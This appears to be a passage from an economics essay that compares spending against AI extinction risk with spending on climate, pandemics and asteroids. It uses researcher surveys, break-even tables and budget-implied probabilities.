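Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and that people mean different things by "doom", with some including the collapse of civilisation. The survey of AI researchers that Jones cites has a similar problem, because it asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and economists have no price for disempowerment.

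Small changes in wording can change researchers' forecasts a great deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers' median dates for two closely related milestones, AI that can do most human work and the full automation of labour, were more than 69 years apart. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the survey asked about extinction or a similar outcome in four ways and got similar answers, with a median of 5 percent for three questions and 10 percent for one. This is a good answer to the complaint about wording, but it does not show that the respondents know anything about the risk.

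A bigger difficulty is how widely the answers vary. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered one version of the question, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. Reports usually quote the median, but expected loss is proportional to the probability, so an analyst who trusted all the respondents equally would use the mean. Using the mean instead of the median more than triples the expected loss, mostly because a minority of respondents gave very high estimates.

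Kauk also asked 241 language models the same question. Their median answer was 10 percent, with a much narrower spread. These answers add no evidence about the danger, since the models probably repeat what people have published, including the survey.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that such questions hide researchers' uncertainty and disagreement, and treat them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. In summer 2024, they asked 4,260 researchers what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3 percent named existential risk, while 4 percent named alignment and control, 9 percent misinformation and 11 percent malicious use.

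The 3 percent figure is a weaker rebuttal than it looks, because a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The answers show which problems come to mind first, not the probabilities and losses that a cost-benefit analysis requires. They are also more than two years old, and AI has improved greatly since then.

Experts have also disagreed about how fast AI would improve. In a 2025 survey cited by *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 percent. That disagreement affects the estimates of danger, because the panel's figures are about five times higher if progress is fast.

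### Working with weak numbers

Without choosing one of these probabilities, a government can work out how likely the disaster would have to be for a given programme to be worth its cost. The table gives this break-even rate for a permanent programme against AI extinction, in the once-only version and with society already averting the five threats on the original list.

| Permanent cost | Removes all the risk | Removes half | Removes a tenth |
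|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of consumption | 1 in 18,000 a year | 1 in 8,900 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 4% of consumption | 1 in 4,400 a year | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 200 |

A sceptic who puts the risk at 1 in 62,000 would reject every programme in the table. Someone who puts it at 1 in 340 would accept all of them except the one that costs 4 percent and removes a tenth of the risk. Both would reject that programme, so they don't need to argue about it.

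For the others, the government can ask how much weight the concerned experts deserve. Assuming that either they or the sceptics are exactly right, the programme that costs 4 percent and halves the risk is worthwhile if the government gives the concerned experts at least a 17 percent chance of being right. This is still a judgement, but an easier one than choosing a probability of extinction directly.

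The same example gives a value for finding out which side is right. If the government thinks each side equally likely to be right, it should go ahead with the programme, but it would regret the 4 percent tax if the sceptics turned out to be right. It should therefore be willing to give up another 1.7 percent of consumption, more than $300 billion a year for the United States, to find out first. If it gives the concerned experts only a one-in-ten chance of being right, it should reject the programme, and finding out is worth 1.8 percent of consumption. These figures are upper limits because no research could settle the question completely, but they are large enough to suggest that studying the danger, and testing what reduces it, should come before very expensive measures.

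Martin and Pindyck recommend something similar in their conclusion. An analyst can run the calculation over ranges of inputs, see which inputs change the answer, and focus research on those. The crucial input for climate change at η = 4 is the chance of extreme losses, while AI has at least two crucial inputs, the probability of a catastrophe and the effect of safety spending.

Some near-term forecasts will also help show which forecasters to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert puts the chance of this by 2050 at 62 percent and the median superforecaster at 70 percent, while the public's figure is 35 percent. Experts and superforecasters both think that if it happens, there is an even chance it will happen by 2035. By then there should be some evidence about who was closer,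 although a record of moderate accidents is weak evidence about extinction.

Fixed thresholds are a cruder alternative. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that many risk-governance frameworks call a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable", a level that would normally require action. Hubinger's minimum of 10 percent over ten years is about 5 percent over five, so it would not meet this threshold. Martin and Pindyck's mega-virus, at 9.5 percent, also falls just short. Such a threshold is a poor guide to spending because it treats human extinction and a serious industrial accident alike and ignores the cost of prevention.

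### What present spending implies

An analyst can also apply Posner's inverse method to recent American budgets. Lashkari puts climate spending at 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP, or roughly $190 billion to $370 billion a year. Chevalier's $3 billion for asteroid defence comes to $300 million a year if it covers a decade. For pandemics, the table uses the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about $8 billion in 2018. This is only a stand-in, because the agency does much other work and other agencies pay for vaccines. The total for AI safety depends on whether it includes companies' routine testing and security, so $1 billion is a trial value.

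The losses cover only Americans, with each life valued at $10 million. The pandemic is the size of Covid-19, which Jones says killed 1.3 million people in the United States. The asteroid is two kilometres wide and kills a quarter of the population. The climate catastrophe permanently lowers GDP by 20 percent, and its losses are discounted at Posner's rate of 3 percent.

| Threat | Yearly spending | Loss | Implied yearly probability | Independent estimate | Share of risk a second budget must remove |
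|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate catastrophe | $190–370 billion | $207 trillion | 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 560 | 1 in 250 | 22–45% |
| Covid-sized pandemic | $8 billion | $13 trillion | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 100 | 6% |
| 2 km asteroid | $0.3 billion | $850 trillion | 1 in 2.8 million | 1 in 250,000 | 9% |
| AI extinction | $1 billion (assumed) | $3.4 quadrillion | 1 in 3.4 million | 1 in 62,000 to 1 in 340 | 0.01–2% |

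AI has the strongest case for more money by the measure in the last column, even if the sceptics are right. If current spending were really $10 billion, spending another $10 billion would have to remove 18 percent of the risk to be worthwhile on the sceptics' estimate, and 0.1 percent on the concerned experts'. Climate looks the least neglected, as it did in Posner's figures, but its row leaves out gradual warming, which most climate spending is meant to address.

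But the last column shows only what the money would have to achieve. On Jones's baseline assumptions, spending $1 billion a year for ten years would remove about 0.011 percent of the risk from AI. That would be just enough for the spending to pay for itself if the concerned experts' probability is right, but about 160 times too little if the sceptics' is. Pandemics at least have a costed plan, from Glennerster and colleagues. An official with another $5 billion a year and no strong view about AI would have good reason to spend it on vaccine capacity.

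### Where AI overlaps with the other risks

AI overlaps with several threats that the table lists separately, especially engineered pathogens. Jones counts somebody using AI to design a lethal virus as part of AI risk, so a list with one row for AI and another for bioterrorism may count the same event twice. Some of the experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute argued that it is becoming hard to imagine a catastrophe that doesn't involve AI. Others disagreed and considered the non-AI dangers large in their own right.

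The remedies may overlap as well. Suppose half of the 0.1 percent AI risk comes from engineered pathogens, and the bioterrorism project on Martin and Pindyck's list would stop those attacks too. The project's x then rises from 0.0013 to 0.0048. If AI catastrophes can recur, its WTP rises from 6 to 20 percent, while its cost stays at 3 percent. Defences against pathogens can therefore be an excellent investment for someone worried about AI, and are useful even if AI turns out to be harmless.

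AI also affects the climate through the electricity it uses. In an earlier round of the same panel, the median expert expected AI to use 7 percent of American electricity in 2030 and 12 percent in 2040. The United States uses about 4,000 terawatt-hours a year. If gas-fired plants supplied 7 percent of that, they would emit about 110 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 0.3 percent of the world total. On Bilal and Känzig's two estimates of the damage per tonne, the harm would be $17 billion or $134 billion a year. A carbon tax would deal with that harm, and the emissions hardly change the chance of a climate catastrophe.

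AI's help could have a larger effect in the other direction. Jones mentions nearly free clean energy as one possible result of advanced AI. In Martin and Pindyck's list, climate qualifies at η = 2 once the cost of averting it falls from 4 percent of consumption to below 3.4 percent. A much smaller reduction in the cost of clean energy, of one-sixth, would achieve this whether or not the list includes AI. Faster vaccine design would similarly lower the cost of averting the mega-virus.

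Slowing AI down would delay these gains, so that loss has to be subtracted from the benefits of any policy that does so. Two rounds of the panel allow a rough comparison. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that experts expect tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. If that gap opens steadily from now, rapid progress saves about 14 million lives by 2050. But rapid progress also raises the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 800 million people from 1 to 5 percent, which adds at least 32 million expected deaths.

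The comparison understates the possible benefits of AI, because it leaves out cancer, heart disease and any rise in incomes that AI might bring. It also combines medians from different questions. Still, it suggests that the health benefits are large enough to include in the calculation but do not obviously outweigh the danger.

### Whether AI belongs beside climate

Some critics think the comparison does harm. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that no data support the 10 percent figure and that it distracts from what is really going on. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* say the neglected problems are discrimination, privacy and labour rights. O'Donovan and colleagues want policymakers to work on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. They found that researchers and the British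 public had the same three most common concerns: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

This objection is partly about attention, and no formula can measure how much one danger takes from another. The part about money can be tested. In Martin and Pindyck's model, averting the AI risk leaves the test for every other threat the same as it was before AI joined the list, so a worthwhile climate project stays worthwhile. Spending on AI displaces spending on climate when a government has a fixed budget for prevention, which is common enough for the critics to have a point.

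Some present harms can be put on the same scale. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cybercrime in 2025, and the median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The expected loss of American lives to AI is worth about $54 billion a year using the sceptics' probability, so this speculative harm is about as large as the well-documented harm from cybercrime. The expected loss rises to $10 trillion a year using the concerned experts' probability, far more than any present harm. Discrimination and the loss of privacy are harder to price, and a model in which everyone has the same income cannot represent harms that fall mainly on particular groups.

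With a fixed budget, the useful comparison is what the next dollar would achieve in each use. We assume that emissions can be cut for $80 a tonne, and we count the benefits to the whole world in every row. For AI, we value 8 billion lives at $1.3 million each, the global figure that Glennerster and colleagues use, and assume that the spending lasts ten years.

| Use of the next dollar | Benefit |
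|---|---|
| Cutting emissions, damage of $149 a tonne | $1.90 |
| Cutting emissions, damage of $1,200 a tonne | $15 |
| AI safety, sceptics' probability, Jones's effectiveness | $0.02 |
| AI safety, sceptics' probability, ten times as effective | $0.19 |
| AI safety, concerned experts' probability, Jones's effectiveness | $3.40 |
| AI safety, concerned experts' probability, ten times as effective | $34 |

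AI deserves more at the margin if the concerned experts are roughly right about the danger and safety research works much better than Jones assumes. He thinks his assumption is cautious, and the first few billion dollars probably do more than an average taken over a year's GDP. But the four estimates for AI differ by a factor of more than a thousand, while the two for emissions differ by a factor of eight and are both above a dollar. Uncertainty about AI is therefore a weak reason to cut climate spending, and it would be better to fund AI safety from consumption, or from the companies building the systems, than from the climate budget.
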